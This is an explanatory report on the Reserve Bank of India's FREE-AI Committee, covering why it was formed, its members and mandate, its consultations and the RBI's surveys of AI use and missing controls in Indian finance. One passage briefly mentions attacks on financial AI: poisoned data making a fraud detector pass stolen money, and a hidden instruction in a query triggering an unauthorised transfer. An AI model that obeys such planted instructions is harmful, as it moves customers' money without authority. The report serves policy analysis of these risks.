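# The Origins and Work of the Reserve Bank of India's FREE-AI Committee

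## Why the RBI decided to set up an AI committee in 2024

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, set up the FREE-AI Committee, a panel of experts, to design a framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in finance. FREE-AI is short for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. Shaktikanta Das, then governor of the RBI, announced the committee on 6 December 2024, and Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, chaired it. The RBI published the *FREE-AI Committee Report* on 13 August 2025. The report sets out seven guiding principles, or sutras, including "Innovation over Restraint".

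That principle is surprising in a bank regulator's publication, especially because less than eight weeks before the announcement, Das had given a speech about ways AI could destabilise the financial system. It is less surprising in light of the RBI's speeches and papers from 2023 and 2024. For a year and a half, senior officials had been urging banks to prepare for AI, and in the announcement the RBI presented controlling risk as a way to gain AI's benefits.

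### The RBI and the rules it already had

The RBI began operating in 1935, and the Indian government has owned it outright since 1949. It runs monetary policy, issues banknotes, and regulates and inspects much of the financial system: commercial banks, co-operative banks (which belong to their members), non-banking financial companies or NBFCs (firms that lend or invest without a banking licence) and payment operators. The institutions it regulates are called "regulated entities". Insurance and the securities markets have separate regulators.

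The RBI also lists a "developmental role" among its functions, meaning promotional work in support of national objectives. Very few central banks have such a mandate, as M. Rajeshwar Rao noted in *Innovations in Banking* (2024), a speech he gave as deputy governor. Because the RBI had a duty to promote as well as regulate, it was unlikely to treat AI purely as a hazard.

The RBI had no dedicated rules for AI in 2024, but its existing rules still applied when banks used it. The committee later described the RBI's approach as "technology agnostic", meaning that a bank had the same duties whether a person or an AI system did the work. A bank that outsources a function remains liable for it. The information technology rules require access controls, audit trails and vulnerability checks, regardless of the software. A digital lender that assesses borrowers by age, income or occupation must do so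 in a way that auditors can follow, and lending apps may collect only necessary data, with the borrower's explicit consent. The customer-service rules also require institutions to run a complaints system.

These rules left gaps. In its 2025 report, the committee pointed out that a bank is not outsourcing when it buys an AI model and runs it itself, so its ordinary internal controls apply. Hiring a firm that uses AI to deliver a service does count as outsourcing, but outsourcing agreements did not explicitly cover AI-specific governance or data confidentiality. The committee also found that the rules needed additions on AI-related disclosures and on vetting suppliers for AI risks. This list dates from 2025, so it is poor evidence of what the RBI had in mind in 2024.

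### How AI came onto the agenda

The RBI's early messages to banks about AI were mostly encouraging. In May 2023 Deputy Governor Mahesh Kumar Jain told banks in a speech on bank governance to prepare for AI and blockchain, according to Kitco News' *The future of banking is in blockchain and AI* (2023). That November RBI Executive Director Jayant Kumar Dash opened the first AI course at an RBI-funded training institute. In *Banking on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)* (2023), Dash said he wanted to "ring a bell" for banks that still had no AI strategy. He cited expert guesses that AI could raise banks' revenues by as much as 30% and cut their costs by 25% or more if they deployed it properly over five to seven years.

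But Dash warned his audience that many products were ordinary algorithms sold as AI, and that much of the investment came from faith or fear of missing out. The risks he listed included privacy breaches, system failures, legal liability and lost jobs. He reviewed foreign governments' efforts, including the European Union's AI Act (then still a proposal) and a new executive order in the United States, and judged that regulation would take a long time. He reminded banks that, in the meantime, existing regulations applied to whatever outcomes AI produced.

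Rao's speech followed six weeks later, on 22 December 2023, and came much closer to a regulatory programme. He sorted his concerns into biased or fragile data, weak governance and lack of transparency. One of his examples was an algorithm that infers a customer's gender from shopping history, or ethnicity from location data, and so can discriminate without being given either fact. He then set out ten things that institutions should consider when they design AI systems, among them fairness, accountability, human oversight and explainability, which is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given output. Several of the ten also appear in the committee's sutras. Rao ended by calling for "a supportive regulatory framework to harness its benefits" while taking account of possible harm, a formula very similar to that of the December 2024 announcement.

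### The draft rules on credit models

On 5 August 2024 the RBI moved from advice to draft rules, though only for lending. Its *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024) dealt with model risk, the risk of loss or harm when a model used for decisions is wrong or misused. The draft covered banks, co-operative banks, NBFCs and the large state-backed development lenders. It defined a credit model as any quantitative method that turns data into an output for credit decisions. This includes both simple scorecards and deep neural networks, although the draft never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

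Each institution would need a board-approved policy, an inventory of its models, and sign-off from a board committee before using a model. Outcomes would have to be "consistent, unbiased, explainable and verifiable". People independent of a model's developers would have to validate it before deployment, after any material change and at least once a year. Validation would include back-testing (comparing past predictions with what then happened) and a search for bias or discrimination. A lender that bought a model from outside would remain responsible for its results, and its contract would have to secure enough documentation for the lender to understand the model. The RBI could also send in its own officials or outside experts.

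The draft would have replaced a chapter of guidance from October 2002 and given institutions six months to validate the models they already used. The RBI (2024) asked for comments by 4 September. The draft shows that the RBI was willing to write binding, detailed duties on bias and explainability before any committee met. But it covered only models used for credit, which excluded chatbots, fraud detectors and marketing tools.

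### Das's warning of October 2024

Das (2024) gave the speech *Central banking at crossroads* on 14 October 2024 at a conference in New Delhi marking the RBI's ninetieth year. He devoted one paragraph to AI, well after discussing monetary policy and private credit. He first said that AI could bring financial institutions new business and profit, then turned to its dangers.

He started with dependence on a few technology providers. Large models need data and computing power that few firms have, so banks tend to rent from the same suppliers. Rao had already observed that only a handful of companies hold enough data to train generative models. Each bank may manage its own contract sensibly and still add to a shared dependence that no single bank can fully assess, let alone reduce.

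This creates a risk of cascading failure. A breakdown in one bank's own system mostly affects that bank, but if a supplier to dozens of banks breaks down, all of them may lose their fraud checks or loan processing at once, and the disruption can spread to everyone waiting for their payments. Das said that failures could spread across the whole sector but did not explain how. The committee later added another channel, in which institutions with similar models make a shock worse by reacting to it in the same way at the same time.

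Das was just as brief on cyberattacks, saying that AI brings new vulnerabilities and makes data breaches more likely. These risks arise because AI gives attackers more targets. Two examples come from the committee's work in 2025. An attacker can slip false records into the data behind a fraud detector, causing it to pass stolen money as normal, or hide an instruction inside a routine query, which may trigger an unauthorised transfer.

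Das's last concern was opacity. A traditional financial model follows rules and parameters that somebody wrote, whereas a learning system adjusts its own, as Rao had explained, so an auditor has no written rule to check. Das applied the point to markets, arguing that if the algorithms behind decisions can't be interpreted, nobody can predict how they will behave under strain.

*The Hindu*'s headline, *RBI Governor warns against financial stability risks from growing use of AI* (2024), fairly summarized Das's remarks. However, he cited no Indian incident, gave no figures for any of these risks, and announced neither a rule nor a committee. He told institutions to put safeguards in place and to "ride on the advantages of AI and Bigtech" without letting the technology companies ride on them.

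The RBI had only indirect evidence of how much AI Indian banks were using by then. A week after the speech, its monthly Bulletin (RBI, 2024) published a study in which Goel, Raut and colleagues counted AI-related terms in the annual reports of 32 banks. Between 2015–16 and 2022–23, the count rose about sixfold at private banks and more than threefold at public ones, and it was higher at larger and better capitalised banks. The researchers acknowledge that a bank can write about AI without using it, or use it without mentioning it. The terms they counted also included cloud computing and big data, so the increases don't reflect mentions of AI alone.

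### The announcement of 6 December 2024

The RBI announced the committee at the end of a monetary policy meeting, along with a cut in the reserves that banks must hold, a higher limit on farm loans without collateral, and a plan for podcasts. The RBI's *Statement on Developmental and Regulatory Policies* (2024), which contains the full text, lists the committee as the ninth of ten items, under the heading "Fintech" rather than the separate heading "Regulation".

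In the two-paragraph item, the RBI said that AI, cloud computing and tokenisation (recording assets as digital tokens) can handle enormous volumes of data, automate complex processes, improve decisions and bring "unprecedented efficiencies". It also said they carry high risks, such as algorithmic bias and problems with data privacy and the explainability of decisions. It reasoned that "to harness the benefits, it is critical to address the attendant risks", and to do so "early in the adoption cycle".

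Taken literally, that sentence makes the benefits the goal and risk control the means. A regulator could easily have made the safety of depositors the goal and limits on AI the means. The word "Enablement" in the committee's name also suggests that the benefits were the goal.

The RBI did not explain why it was better to act early. One likely reason is that controls cost less to build into a system than to add afterwards, and the August draft had shown how much checking existing models could involve. But a regulator that acts early has little evidence to work from. The RBI cited no adoption figures in the announcement, and Goel and colleagues had just written that there was limited quantitative information on actual use. That may be why the RBI asked for a framework that was "adaptable" as well as "robust" and "comprehensive". The committee would "recommend" the framework, but the RBI left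 open whether it should be binding. The RBI would name the committee's members later.

The list of risks had also changed since October. The December list began with bias, which Das had not mentioned in his speech. It left out his main points, dependence on a few suppliers and cascading failure, unless "etc." covers them. Only opacity clearly appears in both, although the data breaches he mentioned are related to the data privacy risk on the December list. The announcement therefore looks more like a return to Rao's 2023 themes, which concerned how institutions treat customers and account for decisions, than a follow-up to Das's warning.

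Das's spoken version, in the RBI's *Governor's Statement* (2024), was shorter and left out the phrase about the adoption cycle. *To set up committee to form framework for ethical use of AI* (Petkar, 2024) attributed the phrase to Das the same day, but it comes from the written statement.

### MuleHunter.AI, the next item on the list

In item ten, directly after the committee, the RBI promoted its own AI product, MuleHunter.AI. It is a machine-learning tool for finding mule accounts, which are bank accounts that criminals use to move stolen money, often in the names of people they have tricked or coerced. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), the RBI's wholly owned subsidiary, built the tool. It first appeared publicly at a trade event in August 2024, according to Informist's *Introduces MuleHunter.ai to identify mule accounts* (2024).

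Banks had been using fixed rules to find mule accounts, flagging a transaction when it met a preset condition. RBIH says on its project page, *MuleHunter.ai*, that these systems were slow and raised many false alarms, so many mule accounts went unnoticed. Its own model looks for patterns in transactions and account details to predict which accounts are suspect. In the December statement, the RBI reported "encouraging results" from a pilot with two large public sector banks and urged others to work with RBIH.

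The RBI, which would later regulate AI in Indian finance, was already developing AI and pressing the banks it supervised to use it. Its statement included no error rate and no explanation of how a wrongly flagged customer could challenge the result, although the RBI had named explainability as a serious risk in the preceding item. There was still a case for the tool, because fraud was a real problem and the old method worked poorly. But the RBI had its own AI project to promote, which gave it a practical reason, beyond its developmental mandate, to want a framework under which banks could adopt such tools with confidence.

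### What can be known about the motive

That last point is an inference, as is much else about the decision. No known public document records who proposed the committee, when, or what alternatives the RBI considered. The published texts show that the stated purpose was to secure the benefits of AI by dealing with its risks early, and that officials had expressed both aims since 2023.

The narrow scope of the August draft is a more plausible cause than Das's October speech. A regulator that had just written rules for credit models might well want something for everything else. Das announced the committee soon after the speech, but the mismatch between the two lists of risks makes it less likely that the speech was the trigger. Foreign regulation may also have played a part, given the attention Dash paid to it. The RBI mentioned neither the draft nor foreign regulation in the announcement.

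In 2025, the committee wrote that the RBI had acted to "further responsible innovation in AI" while protecting consumers, and had created the committee to develop a framework that would support both innovation and adoption. This goes further than the December 2024 text, whose item on the committee does not use the word "innovation". By 2025 the committee had settled on the principle of "Innovation over Restraint", which may have shaped its account.

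## The chair, the members and the mandate

Das announced the committee on 6 December 2024, in his last week as governor. Three days later, the government appointed Sanjay Malhotra to succeed him, as Roychoudhury (2024) reported in *Centre appoints Revenue Secretary Sanjay Malhotra as new RBI Governor*. Das stepped down on 10 December after six years, and Malhotra began a three-year term the next day. Malhotra was therefore governor when the RBI named the committee's members on 26 December.

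Malhotra was a career civil servant. Until his appointment as governor he ran the finance ministry's revenue department, and before that its department of financial services, according to the RBI's *Shri Sanjay Malhotra takes over as RBI Governor* (2024). He had spent about nine months of 2022 on the RBI's board as the government's nominee. His first degree was in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Kanpur. He took office when economic growth had slowed to 5.4% and the RBI was under pressure to cut interest rates, according to ABC News' *India's new central bank governor takes over as economic growth slows*.

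There is little evidence that the committee's later enthusiasm for innovation came from Malhotra, a new governor from a government that wanted growth. The RBI had already put the word "Enablement" in the committee's name under Das, and the written tasks it issued under Malhotra focus more on risk than Das's announcement did. In the acknowledgements of the committee's report, the members thank Malhotra for "the opportunity to contribute" but thank Deputy Governor T. Rabi Sankar for his "vision, insights, and valuable perspectives". The difference may mean that Rabi Sankar had more influence on the report's content.

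### Pushpak Bhattacharyya

Bhattacharyya works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and especially on Indian languages. The RBI had thus picked a specialist in the technology rather than a banker or a former regulator. His university, IIT Bombay, announced the appointment in *Prof. Pushpak Bhattacharyya at the helm of RBI's ethical AI initiative*, which describes the job as regulating AI in finance and the aim as balancing "innovation with accountability". Although this is a publicity notice, it shows how readily people added innovation to the committee's task.

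The report's discussion of whether India needs its own foundation models for finance may reflect the chair's interests. Foundation models are large models that developers train on vast datasets and then adapt to many uses. The committee's members worry that models trained mainly on English and Western text will handle India's languages badly. As one alternative, they suggest "Trinity" models, each designed for a single combination of language, task and domain. A Marathi model might answer common questions about credit risk for small businesses, while a Hindi one might summarise regulations for rural microcredit. The members expect developers to be able to build such models quickly and with moderate resources.

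It is plausible that Bhattacharyya suggested dividing the problem by language and task, since this comes naturally to someone who works on Indian-language processing. This is only an inference, because the committee does not credit the idea to anyone. The members also heard from Sarvam AI, a start-up the government has chosen to build Indian foundation models. In a country with so many languages, the idea could also have come from Sarvam or from another AI academic on the panel.

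### The other seven members

The RBI's *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024), the press release of 26 December, lists eight people:

| Member | Post in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Pushpak Bhattacharyya (chair) | Professor of computer science and engineering, IIT Bombay |
| Debjani Ghosh | Distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog; independent director of the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub; former president of NASSCOM |
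| Balaraman Ravindran | Professor at IIT Madras and head of its data science and AI school |
| Abhishek Singh | Additional secretary in the electronics and information technology ministry |
| Rahul Matthan | Partner at Trilegal |
| Anjani Rathor | Chief digital experience officer at HDFC Bank |
| Sree Hari Nagaralu | Head of security AI research at Microsoft's Indian R&D arm |
| Suvendu Pati (member secretary) | Chief general manager in the RBI's FinTech Department |

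Ravindran was a second academic who could judge technical claims. Singh was the committee's link to the ministry that members later suggested as a source of computing power for AI experiments. Matthan, from the law firm Trilegal, was the only practising lawyer, and Rathor was the only member from a lender.

Ghosh had the widest set of connections, including ties to NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. NITI Aayog had published a national AI strategy in 2018 and a paper on responsible AI in 2021. The RBI calls the panel an "external committee" in its annual report, which is fair for most of the members, but Ghosh sat on the board of the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, the RBI subsidiary that developed the AI tool MuleHunter.AI.

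Nagaralu's work on AI and security was relevant to the cyberattacks that Das had warned about in October. His employer, Microsoft, was a more awkward fit because it is one of the world's largest technology providers, and Das had also warned about dependence on a few of them. There is no sign that his presence kept the subject out of the committee's report, which lists the risk of relying on "a limited number of dominant vendors". Still, the committee included someone from a supplier, and its only member from a customer came from a large bank.

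Most of the members had built AI, used it or made policy for it. Nagaralu worked in security, but nobody on the list held a post in bank supervision, credit risk or consumer protection. A group like this was likely to know what AI could do and to find the obstacles to using it frustrating. Their report does discuss risks at length, but their backgrounds make "Innovation over Restraint" less surprising than it would have been from a panel of bank inspectors.

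### The department behind the committee

The RBI's choice of secretariat may have mattered as much as its choice of members. Pati's FinTech Department supplied six staff, who organised the meetings, did background research, worked on the survey and helped draft the report. *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2025), a chapter of the RBI's annual report, describes the department's job as "fostering innovation in the FinTech ecosystem" while staying alert to the risks. The department's other work that year included trials of a digital currency, a platform to speed up lending, and a hackathon.

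The RBI could have given the committee to its Department of Regulation, which was responsible for the August 2024 draft on credit models. That department instead continued with its own project, and by May 2025 the RBI was planning to widen the final rules from credit models to models in "all relevant functional and operational domains", according to the annual report chapter. One department was therefore preparing binding rules on model risk while another was helping outsiders write a broader framework that covered some of the same ground. The committee may have been freer to think about promoting AI because detailed controls were being worked on elsewhere, but no published document shows that the RBI planned it that way.

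### Who was missing

The RBI asked for a framework for the whole "Indian financial sector", but neither the insurance regulator nor the securities regulator had a seat on the committee. The securities regulator published its own consultation paper on AI in June 2025, when the committee was still working or had just finished. The committee could only recommend that other regulators take part.

The RBI's terms of reference named banks, NBFCs, fintech companies and payment system operators as institutions that might face new requirements, but only banks had a member on the committee, and he came from a large private one, HDFC Bank. No member came from a state-owned bank, a co-operative bank or a small NBFC, although a small lender may have to hire a team to comply with a rule that HDFC Bank can meet with its existing staff. Consumer groups had no seat either, so no member was there specifically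 to represent borrowers whom a model had wrongly refused.

The RBI did let the committee invite "domain experts, industry representatives, RBI departments and other stakeholders", and these guests could take part in its deliberations as well as give evidence. A panel of eight can't represent everybody, and a small panel is easier to run. But guests had less power than members, who chose whom to hear and what to do with the advice, and under whose names the recommendations appeared.

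The committee could have filled the gaps in its membership by inviting outsiders. Its published list of those it met includes a state-owned bank and an NBFC, but no consumer group, co-operative bank or other financial regulator. The members still considered the problems of small institutions, such as their lack of computing power. The absence of consumer groups is more worrying, because the committee said a lot about protecting consumers but decided what they needed without hearing from any organisation that represents them.

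### The five terms of reference

The press release lists five tasks for the committee. The first was to assess how far financial services had adopted AI, in India and globally. The RBI needed this information even though it had launched the EmTech Repository in May 2024, a database for recording how its regulated entities used AI and other new technologies.

The second task was to review how regulators and supervisors abroad approached AI, especially in finance. Here the RBI did not name any country as a model or express a preference between binding law and voluntary guidance, so the committee was free to choose.

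The third task is the longest and the most conventionally regulatory, and on its own it could have produced a draft rulebook. The committee had to identify potential risks, "if any", and recommend a framework for evaluating, mitigating and monitoring them, along with "consequent compliance requirements" for financial institutions. The words "if any" are odd, because the RBI had listed several risks three weeks earlier, but they may just be official habit. The word "consequent" matters more because it ties the requirements to the risks, so the committee had to identify the risks and work out how to control them before saying what institutions must do.

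Fourth, the RBI asked for a framework, "including governance aspects", for the "responsible, ethical adoption" of AI models and applications. Under this task, the committee had to recommend how institutions should adopt AI, on the assumption that they would. It did not have to make them adopt more of it, or faster. The fifth task was "any other matter" related to AI in Indian finance, which gave the members room to go well beyond the other four.

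None of the five tasks mentions promoting AI, funding it or building shared infrastructure for it. The word "innovation" appears in the release only in Ghosh's list of posts, as part of the name "Reserve Bank Innovation Hub". Accounts of the committee's purpose differed. Republic World's *RBI Sets Up Committee To Recommend Framework for Ethical AI* (2024) presented the tasks alongside the RBI's earlier aim of harnessing the benefits of new technology while addressing the risks. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2025), whose partners had met the committee, later described its job as identifying risks and recommending regulatory frameworks. That description is closer to the text of the five tasks, though it omits the one on responsible adoption.

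The committee's final proposals included shared data, subsidised computing power and a fund to help pay for them. The third task doesn't cover these. They fit the fourth only on a defensible but generous reading, in which responsible adoption requires that small institutions can afford AI. The fifth covers them easily. The committee therefore stayed within its mandate, but it gave the promotion of AI more weight than the terms of reference suggested.

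A week after the report was published, Matthan (2025) wrote in *Free-AI* that most frameworks for regulating AI concentrate on risk, and that the committee's was new in how it combined enabling innovation with mitigating risk. In their report, the members say that feedback from the consultations and surveys persuaded them to place "specific emphasis on fostering AI innovation". This explanation is credible but probably incomplete, because the members and their secretariat had good reasons to be receptive to that feedback.

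### Six months from the first meeting

The RBI gave the committee six months from its first meeting to report. This is practical for members with other full-time jobs, since the six months begin only when they can meet. It also makes the deadline hard for outsiders to check, because neither the press release nor the committee's account of how it worked includes the date of that meeting.

The earliest date in the committee's list of hearings is 5 February 2025. If the members first met that day, their report was due on 5 August, eight days before the RBI published it. Matthan's remark in August that he had served "for the past six months" fits a start in February. But the members may well have held a private meeting in January to plan their work, in which case the deadline fell in July. *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025), the RBI press release that accompanied publication,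 gives no submission date and says only that the committee "has since submitted its report". The committee may have finished on time or a few weeks late.

The RBI set no deadline for its own response, and its record with another outside panel suggests a response can take years. In April 2021 it set up an external committee on asset reconstruction companies, which buy bad loans from lenders. The RBI put the main recommendations into effect in October 2022 and was still planning guidelines on the rest in May 2025.

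## Consultations and surveys, January to May 2025

The committee gathered most of its evidence in the first five months of 2025. Its report, which the Reserve Bank of India published that August, describes a four-part method: meetings with outside organisations and RBI departments, two surveys of financial institutions, a review of foreign rules and research, and a check of the RBI's own rules for gaps on AI. These overlapped. The FinTech Department began its survey in January, and both surveys ran until May. The committee held 18 of its 19 listed hearings between 5 February and 9 April, so most guests spoke before full survey results were available.

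### The 19 hearings

On the first day, 5 February, the committee met two RBI departments and the operator of India's main retail payment networks. Later guests came mostly from private companies.

| Type of guest | Heard by the committee |
|---|---|
| RBI departments (2) | Regulation; Supervision |
| Financial institutions (3) | National Payments Corporation of India; L&T Finance; State Bank of India |
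| Technology companies (4) | Sarvam AI; Dell; Microsoft; Infosys |
| Technology entrepreneurs (2) | Kris Gopalakrishnan; Nandan Nilekani |
| Consultancies (2) | Boston Consulting Group; Accenture |
| Law and policy (3) | Khaitan & Co; Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy; Black Dot Public Policy Advisors |
| Industry and professional bodies (2) | Data Security Council of India; Association of Chartered Certified Accountants |
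| Academics (1) | Sandeep K. Shukla, IIT Kanpur |

Eight of the 19 hearings were with technology companies, entrepreneurs and consultancies, and three were with financial institutions. Infosys and two of its co-founders, Gopalakrishnan and Nilekani, had three hearings between them. Gopalakrishnan also chaired the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, and Ghosh sat on its board.

Microsoft's policy team appeared on 2 April before the committee, whose members included a Microsoft employee, Sree Hari Nagaralu. The published list gives only names and dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether he took part that day or what any guest argued. The committee's choice of example toolkits for helping companies use AI responsibly offers limited evidence of influence. The examples came from Infosys, NASSCOM, IBM and Microsoft. The committee had heard from Infosys and Microsoft, and Ghosh used to run NASSCOM. But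 IBM appears on neither list of meetings and was mentioned just as favourably, so a company evidently did not need to meet the committee to be included.

### The secretariat's 58 meetings

The FinTech Department, as the committee's secretariat, met 58 more organisations: 29 banks, 14 NBFCs, 12 fintech companies, the consultancy Ernst & Young, the IT services firm Tata Consultancy Services, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The banks included all 12 large state-owned ones, which partly makes up for the lack of a state-owned bank on the committee. Neither these meetings nor the hearings included an urban co-operative bank or a consumer group.

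The department also says it interviewed technology chiefs at 55 of the 76 institutions in its survey. These interviews were probably the same meetings as the consultations, since removing Ernst & Young, Tata Consultancy Services and OpenAI from the list of 58 leaves exactly 55 names. The committee credits both the consultations and the surveys for its emphasis on innovation, but much of that feedback may have come from the same people in the same conversations.

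In its press release on the report, the Reserve Bank of India described "extensive deliberations with diverse stakeholders". The deliberations could fairly be called extensive, but the guests' interests were less diverse than their lines of business, since most of them sold AI, used it or advised companies that did.

### Foreign rules and outside research

The committee's review of foreign rules seems to have been desk research, because neither list of meetings includes a foreign regulator. The committee distinguished between a single law for every sector (the European Union), separate laws for particular kinds of AI (China), and guidance that leaves decisions to each sector's regulator (the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore). It also listed classification by risk and non-binding national strategies, though these are not really alternatives to the first three, since the EU's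 AI Act appears both as a single law and as a system of classification.

The committee leaned towards guidance over a single law. Citing unnamed "experts", it wrote that a single law brings consistency but reduces flexibility, and it mentioned no drawback of guidance. It also wrote that frameworks designed "in the Western context" concentrate on reducing risk, and that countries of the Global South "may take a different approach". This is one of the clearest signs of how the committee moved from risk to innovation, but its own examples fit the contrast poorly. China has detailed binding rules, while Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was offering firms extra computing power and data to experiment with AI.

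The committee also wrote that in most cases the maturity of AI adoption in a country determines its approach to regulation, which gave the surveys more weight. On that view, a low adoption rate is an argument for lighter rules. The committee cited no evidence for the pattern, and even if countries do behave this way, it doesn't follow that they should. The RBI's announcement had treated early adoption as a reason to act on risks.

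The research on benefits also deserves some caution. The committee relied on Ernst & Young for the claim that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) could improve Indian banking operations by up to 46%. A World Economic Forum paper written with Accenture provided the forecast that financial firms worldwide would invest $97 billion in AI. Both consultancies were on the lists of meetings and earn money from AI projects. The committee used the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, as its source on risks to financial stability.

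### The check of existing RBI rules

The committee reviewed seven sets of RBI rules, on outsourcing of financial services, outsourcing of IT, cybersecurity, digital lending, customer service, fraud and IT governance. For each set, it noted which AI risks the rules already covered implicitly and what the RBI might add.

The 2015 circular on customer service, for example, already deals with customers' rights, complaints and oversight by the board. The committee suggested adding that banks should tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system (in the paragraph on guidance and disclosure) and set up a way to contest AI-driven decisions (in the paragraph on complaints). A customer whose account a fraud model had wrongly flagged could then cite a specific rule when challenging the bank.

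Most of the suggestions are this modest, and the committee phrased nearly all of them with "may". If seven rulebooks each need only a few extra clauses, the case for a separate AI code looks weak. The committee concluded that the RBI might need to issue one document that explains how existing rules apply and fills their gaps.

But this method is much better at finding gaps in existing rules than at identifying where a new set of rules is needed. Each set of rules covers the conduct of individual institutions, and none of the suggested additions deals with Das's main concern, dependence on a few suppliers.

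### How the RBI designed its two surveys

The RBI, not the committee, designed and ran the surveys.

| | Department of Supervision | FinTech Department |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 612 | 76 |
| Dates in 2025 | February to May | January to May |
| Coverage | Banks of various kinds, NBFCs, asset reconstruction companies, state-backed development lenders | Selected banks, NBFCs, fintechs and technology companies |
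| Share of assets | Close to 90% | Over 90% (banks and NBFCs) |
| Form | Short and factual | In-depth, with interviews at 55 institutions |
| Main subjects | AI use, technical infrastructure, governance | Barriers, risks, governance, expectations of regulators |

The smaller survey covers the larger share of assets. The most likely explanation is that the two departments measured against different totals, but the committee's report does not define either one. Both figures show that the surveys reached the institutions that hold most of the assets, but the smaller institutions in the samples may not have been typical of the thousands outside them. The report does not explain how the RBI selected these smaller institutions.

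### How many institutions used AI

The best-known result comes from the larger but shorter survey, in which 127 of the 612 institutions (20.8%) were using or developing AI. According to Lokmat Times, the finance ministry repeated the figure as 21% in a monthly review and attributed it to "detailed surveys", although it came from the short one. Khaitan & Co's client summary introduced the two surveys together as covering regulated entities and fintechs, then attributed the 20.8% to "the survey", but the 612 institutions did not include fintechs as a group.

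The figure depends heavily on which institutions were in the sample. Urban co-operative banks made up 264 of the 612, and only 16 reported using any AI, according to Indian Cooperative's *RBI Panel flags AI gap in Co-op Banks, moots shared ‘Landing Zones’*. Without them, the rate rises to 111 of 348, or 32%. The smallest class of urban co-operative bank, mostly those with deposits of up to ₹1 billion, reported no AI use, and the next two classes were both below 10%. Among the 171 NBFCs, 27% used AI in some way, while no asset reconstruction company did.

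Each institution also counts once, whatever its size, so a co-operative bank with a few branches has the same weight as the State Bank of India. Adoption was higher among the large banks, so the share of banking assets held by AI-using institutions must be well above 20.8%, though the RBI gave no such figure. The results also depend on which institutions are sampled. *Cloud, AI-ML top emerging techs adopted by Indian banks, reveals RBI survey* (Panda, 2024) reports that the RBI asked 12 state-owned and 19 private banks about new technologies in an earlier survey, in November 2024, and that AI was one of the two they had adopted most widely.

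The definition of adoption was generous, however. An institution qualified if it had deployed or was developing an AI system for even one use. Simple rule-based systems that do not learn from data also counted, though many people would not call them AI. A stricter definition would have produced a lower number, perhaps much lower, since most respondents relied largely on rule-based systems and moderately complex machine learning.

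So 20.8% is a poor measure of how much AI there was in Indian finance. The gap between large and small institutions is better supported, since it appears in the survey, the follow-up interviews and the separate study of annual reports by Goel and colleagues. The institutions blamed limited capacity, a weak business case and the cost of infrastructure. The gap also makes economic sense. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report on Currency and Finance* (2024) suggested that large banks may gain more from going digital because it requires a large initial investment.

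The RBI's survey is also dated. Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) reports that seven in ten chief data officers said in 2026 that their banks were using AI "actively". Zeta, a company that sells banking technology, surveyed 40 executives at 18 large banks and NBFCs to get that result. It can't be compared with the RBI's 20.8% to measure growth, because Zeta's sample left out the small institutions that lowered the RBI's figure.

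### What they used it for

The RBI counted 583 AI applications, again including those still in development. Customer support was the most common use, at 15.6%, followed by credit underwriting (13.7%), sales and marketing (11.8%) and cybersecurity (10.6%). Many of the cybersecurity tools were ready-made products from outside suppliers. Applications in development included coding assistants and tools for internal administration.

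The committee described these leading uses as typically lower in risk, which is hard to accept for credit underwriting. The same report lists credit approvals among "high-stakes applications", and credit models were the only kind for which the RBI had already drafted binding rules. The discrepancy is partly explained by the category, which combined models that score borrowers with software that reads loan documents. A misread document is usually easier to correct than an unfair refusal. The published percentages do not separate the two uses, so they can't show how many institutions were using a learning system to assess borrowers.

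Interest in generative AI was much wider than its use. In the FinTech Department's survey, 67% of the 76 institutions, or about 51, were exploring at least one application. According to the interviews, most of these were experiments, such as internal chatbots for staff. Institutions hesitated to use generative AI in customer-facing financial services, citing concerns about sensitive data, bias and outputs they could not explain.

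### The missing controls

The most worrying results concern the 127 institutions that reported AI:

| Practice | Share of the 127 |
|---|---|
| Retrain models periodically | 37% |
| Check for bias and fairness | 35% |
| Keep a human involved in decisions | 28% |
| Monitor for drift | 21% |
| Keep audit logs | 18% |
| Use tools that explain outputs | 15% |
| Audit regularly | 14% |
| Monitor performance in real time | 14% |
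| Have a protocol for reducing bias | 10% |

Drift is a model's loss of accuracy when real-world conditions or incoming data no longer resemble those it learned from. SHAP, an explanation tool, estimates how much each input, such as a borrower's income, contributed to a particular output.

Some of these shares look worse than they are. An institution still building its first system has no live performance to monitor, and one that uses a simple set of fixed rules can read the rules and hardly needs SHAP. The right denominator for several rows would be the number of institutions with a learning model in operation, which is smaller than 127.

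This excuse is weaker for audit logs, because any system that affects customers needs a record of what it did, and the RBI's IT rules already required audit trails. Either many institutions had not followed those rules for their AI systems, or they did not think the rules applied. The committee's wording is consistent with the second explanation, since it wrote that these duties "may be extended" to AI.

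The 35% who checked for bias did so only during development, so a lender might test a credit model once and never learn that it had begun to treat some applicants unfairly as its customers changed. The yearly validation in the RBI's draft rules would be more likely to catch this.

Only about a quarter of respondents reported a formal process for dealing with AI failures, and about a third, mainly large banks, reported some kind of board-level framework. Like the other findings, these figures are what institutions told their regulator, and in the larger survey they were answering the department that inspects them. They had a reason to overstate their controls, which suggests that the true rates were, if anything, lower. The published findings show that safeguards were thin, but they include no count of wrongly refused loans, false fraud alerts or customer complaints, so they cannot be used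 to measure the resulting harm.

The surveys were also not well placed to detect risks that institutions share. Respondents named data privacy, cybersecurity, governance and reputation among their main risks. A bank can see these from the inside, but only someone who compares many banks' contracts can see that they depend on the same suppliers. Such dependence was worth checking for, because over 80% of banks in the November 2024 survey that Panda described had outsourced at least one new technology wholly or partly.

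### What institutions wanted from the RBI

According to the committee, "85% of the respondents (68)" to the FinTech Department's survey saw a need for a regulatory framework. The percentage and the count don't match if all 76 answered, because 68 of 76 is 89%. The Reserve Bank of India's web version has the same numbers.

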